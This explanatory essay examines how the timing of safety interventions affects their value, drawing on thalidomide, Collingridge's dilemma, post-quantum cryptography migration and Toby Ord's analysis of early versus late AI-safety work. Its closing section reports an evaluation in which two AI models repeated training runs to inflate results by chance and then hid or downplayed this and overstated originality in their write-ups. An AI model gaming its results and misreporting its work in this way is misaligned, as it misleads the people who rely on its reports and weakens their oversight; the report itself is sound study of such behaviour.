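# How the value of safety interventions depends on lead time before deployment

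## What lead time is and why good timing is hard

Lead time is the time between the start of work on a safety measure and the deployment of the technology it is meant to make safe. When a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, the law already required evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. The medical officer Frances Kelsey refused approval because the application lacked this evidence, and the drug never went on the market there (FDA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*). Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, often for morning sickness, and began to withdraw it only in November 1961. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, according to Vargesson (2015), *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*.

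WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports a toll of more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. When Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide, nobody had shown that it damages embryos. Researchers in Germany and Australia made that link about a year later. She objected that the manufacturer's evidence was poor, and the rule made the manufacturer responsible for supplying better evidence.

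An *intervention* is any deliberate step to reduce harm from a technology, such as research, a design change, a fix, a standard, a law or an institution. *Deployment* is the point when people put a technology to real use. For AI, that may mean use inside the company that built the system, by its customers or by everyone, so the word needs a qualifier saying which.

Suppose a builder decides in January to put sprinklers into a block of flats whose residents arrive in December. The lead time is eleven months. Designing, buying and fitting the sprinklers takes eight months. This is the *time needed*, which runs from the start of an intervention until it protects people, including the time they take to adopt it. If the builder starts only after the residents have arrived, the job is a *retrofit*, the addition of a safeguard to something already built or in use. The pipes must then go behind finished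 walls, which is a small example of *lock-in*, the growing cost of changing a technology once people, products and investments depend on it.

*Decay* is the share of its value that an intervention loses with each month of delay. If starting to install sprinklers this month would prevent twenty injuries, and starting next month would prevent nineteen, the decay is 5 per cent a month. Value is measured against the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the intervention. If a new fire code would have required sprinklers in the building a year later anyway, the value of the builder's decision includes only the injuries prevented during that year.

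Starting work on a safeguard a year earlier can help more than finishing the rollout a year faster. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) describes a simulation of institutions trying to catch up with AI. Starting a year earlier cut the simulated burden on society by about 64 per cent, while doubling administrative speed, which shortened the rollout by a year, cut it by about 30 per cent. Nobody has measured this in a real institution. The difference is largely arithmetic, because an earlier start moves the whole rollout forward by a year, while shortening the rollout by a year moves its midpoint forward by only six months. The same arithmetic should apply to any safeguard that takes effect gradually. If a safeguard protects nobody until it is complete, starting a year earlier and shortening the rollout by a year are worth the same.

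### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and that once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee how it would affect air quality. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the argument formally. Either people try to control a technology by predicting its effects, and fail because early predictions are unreliable, or they react to the effects as they appear, and fail because the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge called these two branches the prediction horn and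 the control horn.

People who advise governments on AI describe the same problem under newer names. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They also warn that a measure adopted too early may become entrenched even though it does not work. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the Collingridge dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

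According to Croy, Collingridge argued that technologies get harder to change over time because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) connects it to what the economist Brian Arthur called lock-in. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson puts more weight on politics, arguing that by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups have developed an interest in keeping it as it is.

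The internet is an example of both. Its first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another, and its designers planned more for standalone machines than for networked ones. Academics were already pressing for better security in the 1970s, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The security gaps remained as the internet went from a defence project to a commercial network, and by 2002 so many providers, governments, rights holders and users had a stake in it that it was too late to secure its foundations. Bommasani and colleagues grant that AI differs, since developers can test it in isolation and have more control over its public deployment. That is some reason to expect weaker lock-in for models that a company runs on its own machines. That reason doesn't apply to *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters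 anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them.

### Two curves and the best moment to act

The dilemma arises because knowledge of a technology's harms grows over time, while the technology becomes harder to change. The best time to act depends on the shapes of these two curves, as a toy calculation shows. Let K(t) be the chance of choosing the right safeguard at time t, and E(t) the share of the technology that can still be changed. The expected result of acting at time t is then K(t) × E(t).

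If knowledge rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten years while ease falls evenly from 1 to 0, their product peaks at year five. If ease instead halves every year, the peak comes after about seventeen months, when the chance of choosing well is still only 14 per cent. If ease never falls, it is best to wait the full ten years. The formula leaves out the harm that people suffer in the meantime. Including that harm makes the best date earlier in every case where waiting was better than acting at once.

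Real curves vary. Parson mainly argues that a new technology need not bring an unfamiliar danger. Even a novel engine emits pollutants whose chemistry scientists already understand, so regulators may know a lot from the first day. Strong control is also possible with little knowledge of the risks. Engineers could build several layers of protection into nuclear plants, although nobody could calculate the risks reliably, because the plants are few, technically competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.

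Parson's hard cases include newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as the one that threatened the ozone layer, and dangers that depend on how people choose to use a technology. They also include technologies with no clear boundary, where one name covers many different activities. Parson, writing around 2016, put AI in this last group. That description still fits AI as a whole, though perhaps not every risk within it. For example, a model that helps a novice handle a known pathogen is a new route to an old danger, which people can know a fair amount about early.

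Knowledge also doesn't grow by itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) responds to some researchers who want AI policy to wait for firm evidence of harm, arguing that too much insistence on evidence before action can make the evidence harder to gather. This argument is persuasive for at least the policies that generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several of these, including systems for reporting harm after a model's release. Waiting for firm evidence before setting up such a system would delay the collection of that evidence.

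### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects early, and tried to make technology easier to control later by keeping decisions correctable. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when a mistake does little damage and people can discover it and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that this favours keeping several technical options open, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when repair costs are unknown. Collingridge also listed "long lead time" as a mark of an inflexible technology, but he used the phrase in the engineer's sense, to mean the time it takes to build something.

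Collingridge admitted that correctability has drawbacks, such as the loss of economies of scale when units are small. Croy objects that a developer cannot decide how much correctability to build in without estimating how often mistakes will occur and how bad they will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, worry that strict use of the criteria could stop the development of new technologies altogether.

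Croy seems right about the budget. The objection has less force when two designs cost about the same but engineers could reverse one in a week and the other in ten years, since preferring the first requires little forecasting. Croy draws the moderate conclusion that prediction is a matter of degree and that at least some of the options under development should be correctable.

For AI, the remedy is now to write rules that legislators expect to revise. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI. They recall that early railway authorities worried about passengers suffocating at speeds above 20 miles an hour but neglected the boilers, which exploded. A first rule may well aim at the wrong danger, so lawmakers should be able to change it easily. However, they concede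 that agreement on rules is hard to win and that institutions prefer stability. Rules and safeguards therefore both tend to stay as they are.

The American drug rule avoided much of this by making the seller produce evidence before sale, so nobody had to guess in advance what a drug might do. At that stage, Kelsey could refuse approval and still grant it later.

### Two clocks

Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge was "not very specific" about what early and late mean. The words have at least two meanings. A safeguard can be late relative to the spread of a technology (how many people use it and how much they have built on it) or relative to the harm, and it may be late in one sense but on time in the other.

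In 1988 the internet was still early in its spread and had yet to become a commercial network, but security was already too late to prevent harm. That year a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. Within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected computers, Bommasani and colleagues report.

AI is the opposite case. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By then, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the safeguards came late relative to AI's spread. But they were arguably on time relative to the harm, because the companies acted on test results before releasing those models rather than waiting for an attack.

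Thalidomide was withdrawn late by both clocks, but the withdrawal still worked. Vargesson reports that the malformations then stopped appearing, apart from later cases in Brazil, where leprosy patients shared the drug with others. The drug harms an embryo only between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, so the withdrawal could not help women already past that window, but it came fully in time for those not yet pregnant.

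Nobody knows in advance when a single catastrophe will happen, but people can try to estimate the *hazard*, the chance per month that it happens given that it has not happened yet. While the hazard stays low, a safeguard that is introduced long after a technology has spread still has a fair chance of coming before the harm. Regulation of familiar pollutants has often lagged at first and then caught up, but Parson counts this as a success only if the environment tolerates the delay without sudden or permanent collapse.

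### Cliffs, slopes and plateaus

The harm from delaying a safeguard depends on how its value changes as its start moves later. Sometimes there is a cliff, a date after which the safeguard is worthless. For example, travel insurance bought the day after a suitcase is lost does not cover that suitcase. Fixes for the year 2000 bug also had a cliff, but unusually, its date was known in advance.

Pension saving is an example of a slope. Each month without a contribution makes the eventual pension a little smaller, and no single month is decisive. On a plateau, delay makes little difference for a long time. For example, a sound wooden window frame can be repainted this summer or next with much the same result, until the wood starts to rot.

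The value of a single safeguard can follow more than one of these shapes over time. The builder with eleven months to do eight months of work loses little by waiting until April. After that, each month of delay leaves the residents without sprinklers for another month, and the cost of the job jumps once the plasterers have finished. The shape also depends on whose protection one counts. For a single pregnancy, the value of withdrawing thalidomide dropped to nothing within about two weeks, but across all pregnancies in the countries that sold it, the value fell gradually as each month of delay harmed more children.

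People who say a safeguard comes too late usually assume that its value drops sharply after some point, while those who say it comes too early assume that its value stays level for a while. Both claims need evidence about how the safeguard's value changes over time, which the date alone does not provide. Many people already use AI, so much of the safety work that begins now is late relative to AI's spread. Two open questions are how much this late work can still achieve and which kinds of intervention lose value fastest.

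## Comparing the time a safeguard needs with the time left: quantum-proof encryption

A safeguard works fully only if the time it needs is shorter than the time left, so a judgement about timing starts by comparing the two. The best-documented example is encryption. For about ten years, cryptographers have been replacing the methods that keep internet traffic private, because a large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break them. Here, deployment means the first use of such a computer by an attacker, and the lead time is the time left until then.

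### What a quantum computer would break

Before two computers can exchange private messages, they must agree on a secret key over a line where others may be listening. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. In RSA, which dates from 1978, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can split that product into its primes can work out the private key. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. Nobody has published a way to do it quickly on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family with shorter keys, relies on a different hard problem.

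A quantum computer would find the primes through a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat. Halfway through this cycle the remainder is 4, and its neighbours, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For the 617-digit numbers common in RSA, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer could find its length with a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, and a variant breaks elliptic-curve cryptography.

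Public-key methods are slow, so browsers and messaging apps use them only at the start of a conversation, to agree on a key for symmetric encryption, which is faster. Symmetric encryption resists quantum computers if its keys are long enough, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. But an eavesdropper can record the whole conversation and, once a quantum computer exists, recover the key from the start of the recording and read the rest. The NSA (2026), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, warned in December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

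Public-key cryptography also produces digital signatures. The owner of a private key signs a file with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Phones use these signatures to check that an update comes from the manufacturer, and browsers use them to check that a bank's website really belongs to the bank. An attacker with a quantum computer could work out the private key and forge signatures.

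### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reduced the timing question to three numbers. Let x be how many years the data must stay secret, y how many years the migration to new algorithms takes, and z how many years remain until the attack is possible. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect some of the data.

The migration ends y years from now, and the last unprotected message goes out just before then. It has to stay secret for another x years, until x + y years from now. If the attack becomes possible before that, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

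An attacker can make use of a message sent in year t if t + x is greater than z, so everything sent from year z − x until the migration ends is exposed. That is x + y − z years of traffic, some of it perhaps sent before today. Once x + y is greater than z, each month of delay in starting the migration exposes another month of traffic. If x + y is smaller than z, the difference is spare time, and a delay that fits within it exposes nothing.

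The table applies this to three examples, with made-up but plausible values for x and y. It uses two dates for the attack, the end of 2035 (z = 9) and the end of 2030 (z = 4).

| Example | x | y | x + y | If z = 9 | If z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | 50 | 5 | 55 | 46 years short | 51 years short |
| Web session | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 years to spare | 2 years to spare |
| Signing key in hardware | 0 | 17 | 17 | 8 years short | 13 years short |

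The medical record belongs to a young patient who wants it private for life. Here x alone is greater than z, so an attacker could eventually read everything the hospital sends during its five-year migration, along with older traffic that somebody recorded. Finishing the migration in three years would still protect two more years of records.

In the web session, someone looks up a train time, which no longer needs to be secret the next day. If the same person types in a password and keeps it for ten years, x becomes ten years and no spare time is left.

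The device checks signatures on updates with a key stored in a chip that cannot be rewritten. A signature does not keep data secret, so x is zero. The manufacturer needs two years to release a new chip, and the last devices sold with the old one stay in service for another fifteen, so y is seventeen years. Owners could shorten y by scrapping devices early, but this would cost them money.

A shortfall leads to harm only if someone has recorded the traffic and thinks it worth decrypting on a scarce quantum computer. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he does not much mind who reads his Amazon purchase history by then. The value of x therefore varies widely between users, and a warning meant for intelligence agencies may not apply to retailers.

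### Recorded secrets and forged signatures

A hospital that upgrades its encryption in 2031 protects the records it sends from then on, but neither the upgrade nor any later fix can protect a copy that somebody made in 2027.

Delay is much easier to make up for with signatures than with encryption, because nobody can use a quantum computer to forge a signature until a working one exists. If the owner of a key replaces it and everyone stops trusting the old one the day before then, the owner loses nothing by waiting. Even the parties to a thirty-year contract can sign it again with a newer algorithm.

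This is why the industry worked on encryption first. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, argued that new signatures only add work while the attack is far off. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) gives the same reason for the slower adoption of the new signature algorithms.

Once the attack is possible, the order of urgency can reverse. SecureWorld's *Google Sets 2029 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) reports that Google wants to fix signatures beforehand because nobody can repair a compromised infrastructure retroactively. That seems too strong for most signatures, since an operator can usually cancel a key and reinstall the affected machines. But the operator can't undo what an intruder does in the meantime. Devices that accept forged updates are also hard to repair, because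 the owner can no longer trust the update system to deliver the fix.

In the terms of the previous section, encryption is on a slope and signatures face a cliff. To avoid the cliff, work on signatures has to start no later than year z − y, and y is large because Cloudflare expects the work to take years. Cloudflare explains that operators must first add the new algorithms and then switch off the old ones, since an attacker could otherwise trick two computers into using the weaker kind. After that, they must change every password and access token that the old system exposed. They also depend on suppliers who have to take the same steps.

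### What a ten-year head start achieved

In 2015 the NSA advised suppliers who had not yet moved from RSA to elliptic curves to save their money and prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms, though no standard for these existed yet. NIST, the American standards institute, set up an open competition to find them, and the wider shift dates from around 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. In August 2024 NIST published the first three standards. The most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

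Some companies began work before the text was final. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and turned on quantum-resistant encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022. By April 2026 this protected over 65 per cent of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare. The share of all websites that had upgraded was much smaller. EFF put it at up to about four in ten in the spring of 2026, though measurements varied widely. The share of traffic is higher because the large platforms upgraded early and receive a large part of all visits.

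Estimates of z, the time left, then shrank. In late March 2026 Google announced a much better quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves. It kept the algorithm secret but published a proof that it had it. On the same day the quantum-computing firm Oratomic estimated that a machine with 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break P-256, a curve used across the internet. Qubits make errors, so engineers combine several physical qubits into one reliable one. This typically takes about a thousand physical qubits in superconducting machines, but Oratomic estimated that it would take only three or four in machines built from neutral atoms. Cloudflare concluded that the attack would be possible well before the usual forecasts of 2035 or later, and inferred from Google's behaviour that Google was worried about an attack as soon as 2030. Google set a 2029 deadline for its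 own migration, and Cloudflare adopted the same deadline.

Governments kept longer deadlines. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 requires federal agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031, and to complete the whole migration by 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, instead describes the order as moving the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. For an agency with thousands of minor systems, the two reports differ by five years on when it must finish migrating them.

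In October 2026 the American research organisation MITRE found that suppliers were shipping the new key exchange while signatures lagged (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). That order made sense when the attack seemed more than a decade away, but it left a long job until late. Cloudflare's plan for signatures runs from April 2026 to 2029, or about three years. An organisation that starts a three-year job in December 2026 will finish a year before the end of 2030, but one that starts in 2028 will finish after 2030.

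Because of those ten years, finished standards already existed when z fell. NIST's competition took about eight years. If it had begun in 2026 and taken as long, the first standards would have appeared in 2034, well after the earliest date that experts now fear. A competition under pressure might have gone faster, but only up to a point, because confidence in an algorithm comes largely from years of failed attempts by experts to break it. Most of the time went into choosing and checking the algorithms. Adding ML-KEM to browsers and large websites was comparatively quick because a few companies control most of that software.

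The spare time calculated from Mosca's inequality is only as reliable as the estimate of z, and the forecasts behind that estimate moved by roughly five years within weeks. Someone who calculated in 2025 that a migration could wait until 2029 would have done the arithmetic correctly but still started too late for an attack in 2030.

### The findings of late 2026

Around the start of December 2026, bad news about the new algorithms and bad news about the old ones came within three days of each other. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) treat these as separate events and consider the news about the old algorithms far more important in practice.

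The new algorithms concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are secure as long as it is hard to find the grid point closest to a given position. Both standards use grids with extra algebraic structure to keep keys small. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* that the company produced the work with unreleased versions of its Claude models.

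The result means that enlarging the grid's structured blocks adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, because the work needed for an attack grows more slowly with block size. Suppose cryptographers double the block size n from 1,024 to 2,048. If the attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n multiplies the work by a number with 309 digits. If it takes n to the power log₂ n steps, a simple example of the growth rate that Anthropic found, doubling n multiplies the work by only about two million.

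Both standards, however, keep blocks small, with n at 256, and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks. At that size, the new attack needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the first statement from a panel of outside cryptographers. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the slower lattice systems that lack the extra structure.

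CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. Ryan advises organisations that already use the new standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to leak data through a mistake in a hurried change than through this attack.

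On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The new reason was that AI developers had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement that Matishak and Martin quote, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". None of the agencies named the affected algorithms.

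In its technical guidance, the NSA lists several methods for operators to find and remove, including some that protect websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies. It does not call these methods broken, and it had not approved them for national security systems. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap and leaves the lattice standards unchanged. The private discoveries are therefore probably different from Anthropic's published ones, though Matishak and Martin found this unclear.

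*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses about the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, infers from the list that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, but he adds that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may mean only that an attack takes less work than it should. Nobody has publicly confirmed either account. Bellovin takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

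As of 5 December 2026, nobody has published a practical attack on RSA at the recommended key lengths, on P-256, on the two lattice standards or on symmetric encryption with long keys. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. But if Valsorda is right, z for those curves no longer depends on progress in quantum computing, and it may be shorter than any of the forecasts above.

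Critics object to both the haste and the secrecy. Schneier wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the call surprised him because the algorithms are relatively new. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 repairs, without the years of planning and testing. In its statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its new standards and urged a faster migration, but Soghoian complains that it named no algorithms.

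The objection to secrecy is partly right, because an operator who does not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which systems to fix first. Publishing the attack would help attackers, but naming the algorithm would reveal much less, and the NSA's list of methods to remove has already prompted people to guess which one it is.

### Why algorithms should be easy to replace

Organisations that start early risk choosing badly. In 2005 the NSA urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves, and ten years later it told those who had not yet moved not to do so. If the reports about P-256 are right, organisations that followed the first advice promptly may now be worse protected against ordinary computers than those that kept RSA and lengthened their keys. They had good reasons to move at the time. Organisations that have just adopted ML-KEM could be unlucky in the same way.

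Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable, and cryptographers call their version of this crypto-agility. An organisation keeps a list of where it uses each algorithm, writes software so that engineers can replace algorithms, and buys equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for longer keys. These measures shorten y, the time a migration takes. If the next migration takes two years instead of ten, an attacker can read up to eight fewer years of traffic.

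Agility does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded, so replacing a weak algorithm in 2030 does nothing for a message recorded in 2027. For messages that may be recorded, CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes that rely on different mathematics, such as an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. This largely answers Schneier's worry about new algorithms, because a sound hybrid is at least as hard to break as the old algorithm alone. Hybrids are somewhat slower, and their added complexity gives programmers more room for mistakes.

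A hybrid still fails if both parts fail, and news in late 2026 raised doubts about lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography in the same week. NIST has already chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG wants standards bodies to add more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

Encryption is hardest to change later in hardware. EFF expects some secure chips for processing private data in the cloud to miss the 2029 date, because new hardware spreads slowly. When the industry retired SHA-1, an older algorithm, shop payment terminals were among the last devices to change. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. A chip bought in December 2026, with a fifteen-year life and an unchangeable signing key, would stay in service until the end of 2041.

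## Which safety work has to start early and which can wait

Cryptographers have known since 1994 which of their algorithms a quantum computer would break, and how. People who work on AI safety can rarely describe a danger so exactly years in advance, so a safeguard they design today may not fit the systems that later cause trouble. When to start therefore depends not only on how the time a safeguard needs compares with the time left, but also on how much more the same work would achieve if done later.

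Existential risks are dangers that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against these risks is worth most, and set out the considerations for working early and for waiting.

### Ord's reasons for working early or late

Ord's reason for working late is that people see distant threats less clearly than near ones, which he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she worked on an unimportant part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Someone who spent 2014 working out how to write an AI system's goals by hand, as a formula, was preparing for a kind of machine that the industry did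 not build. Ord thought specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is what Ord calls course setting, which means finding out that an effort is misdirected and correcting it. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI safety, and half of it goes to a problem that AI companies would solve anyway for commercial reasons. If the foundation notices after one year instead of five, it can redirect $20 million.

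Self-improvement also pays off over time. Ord limits the term to lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or an organisation that is less likely to collapse. Suppose a team needs 10 days to set up its safety tests for each new AI model, and could spend 60 days writing software that cuts this to 2 days. The team would save 100 days overall if 20 more models are coming, but lose 20 days if only 5 are.

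Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year doubles in two or three decades, but recruitment can bring growth much faster, and Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Suppose a researcher can either do research or spend two years training two other people, who then work as well as their teacher. Working alone for ten years produces ten researcher-years. Training two people first leaves three researchers with eight years each, or 24 researcher-years. If all three then train two more people each, nine researchers have six years each, or 54 researcher-years. The table shows how much research they finish before three different deadlines.

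| Time spent on training first | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 5 years | Deadline in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 years | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 years | 0 | 9 | 54 |
| 6 years | 0 | 0 | 108 |
| 8 years | 0 | 0 | 162 |

These figures overstate the value of growth because they are based on the assumptions that the recruits would otherwise have done something unrelated and that there are always enough good candidates and jobs. Ord expected recruitment to level off once the most interested people had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

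In the last row, 81 people do all the research in the final two years. That works only if they can do all of it in parallel. Some work has what Ord calls serial depth, a long series of steps that must each be finished before the next begins, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

Let S be the months that such steps take, and P the person-months of other work, which n people can share evenly. If the other work doesn't overlap with these steps, the project takes S + P/n months. With S at 24 and P at 120, one person needs twelve years, ten people need three years, and 120 people need 25 months. Adding more people can't bring the total below 24 months, so serial depth sets a minimum for the time needed, which is y in Mosca's inequality.

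An example in AI safety is a study of whether a training method keeps a model honest over long use. Researchers train a model, let people use it for six months, examine what went wrong, change the method and start again. Four rounds take at least two years, however many researchers take part. Ord was least certain about this consideration because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most. NIST's eight-year search for new encryption suggests that some sequences of steps take longer.

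Ord's advice depended on having a lot of time. In the survey he used, the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific dangers in the decades after that. Early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or helps to attract money and people. He also favoured building up flexible resources, such as money and political influence, because they stay useful if the danger turns out to be different from the one expected.

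Twelve years after Ord wrote his Global Priorities Project essay, an editor at the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts a copy, recommended it again and asked whether the movement had spent the decade well. One reader answered that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. This answer gives Ord some support, though there is no way to test how the decade would have gone otherwise.

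His reasoning leads to different advice when less time is left. Growth has fewer years to produce benefits, as the three-year column of the table shows, and the dangers are easier to see. Nobody knows how much time is left, and Owen Cotton-Barratt's model and a later essay by Ord address that uncertainty. But a plan suited to 25 years would delay too much direct work if only three remain.

### The case for waiting

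Even with little time left, there are good arguments for doing most safety research as late as possible, because researchers who wait can study the systems that matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

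If Amodei is right, a year of safety research in 2026 is worth several from before 2023. He gives no measurement, and his view of 2023 is convenient for his company, which did not slow down then. However, he uses the same reasoning to argue for slowing down now. His claim is about models as things to study, so it would hold even if AI never did any research itself.

Some early work remained useful for later systems. In 2017 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught simulated robots to move by asking people which of two video clips looked better, and AI companies later trained chatbots in much the same way. The method needed only a system that could learn from feedback, so it still worked after the systems themselves had changed completely. The difficulty of foreseeing what future systems will look like most hinders research that depends on their details.

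Waiting also makes research cheaper. Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, writes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology. Epoch AI's report *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts the fall at about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a foundation that waits a year to spend its money can buy about thirteen times as much AI work of the same quality.

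The argument for waiting is strongest if AI systems can soon do safety research much faster than people. If they could do a human team's yearly output in a week, a year of human work today would save only a week of AI work later. AI companies report that they are moving in this direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one such case and reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about its research direction. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, cautions that AI's contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that companies tend to report their successes.

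METR also found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research.

The same acceleration also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster progress could outrun people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. Suppose a dangerous system is 24 months away, and AI then doubles the speed of the research that leads to it, leaving 12 months. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, those 12 months produce as much safety research as the 24 would have. If AI doubles the speed of only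 half the safety work, they produce as much as 16 months would have at the original speed. Leaving safety work to AI therefore makes sense only if AI speeds it up about as much as the rest of AI research.

### How AI did as a researcher in 2026

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method on its own. Epoch gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to find a new way to improve a language model after its basic training, and to beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that method.

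GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement. A generous estimate for Sol is 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from older techniques.

Both models also overstated their results. When they made no progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods as more original than they were. Anyone relying on such a report would have to check every result.

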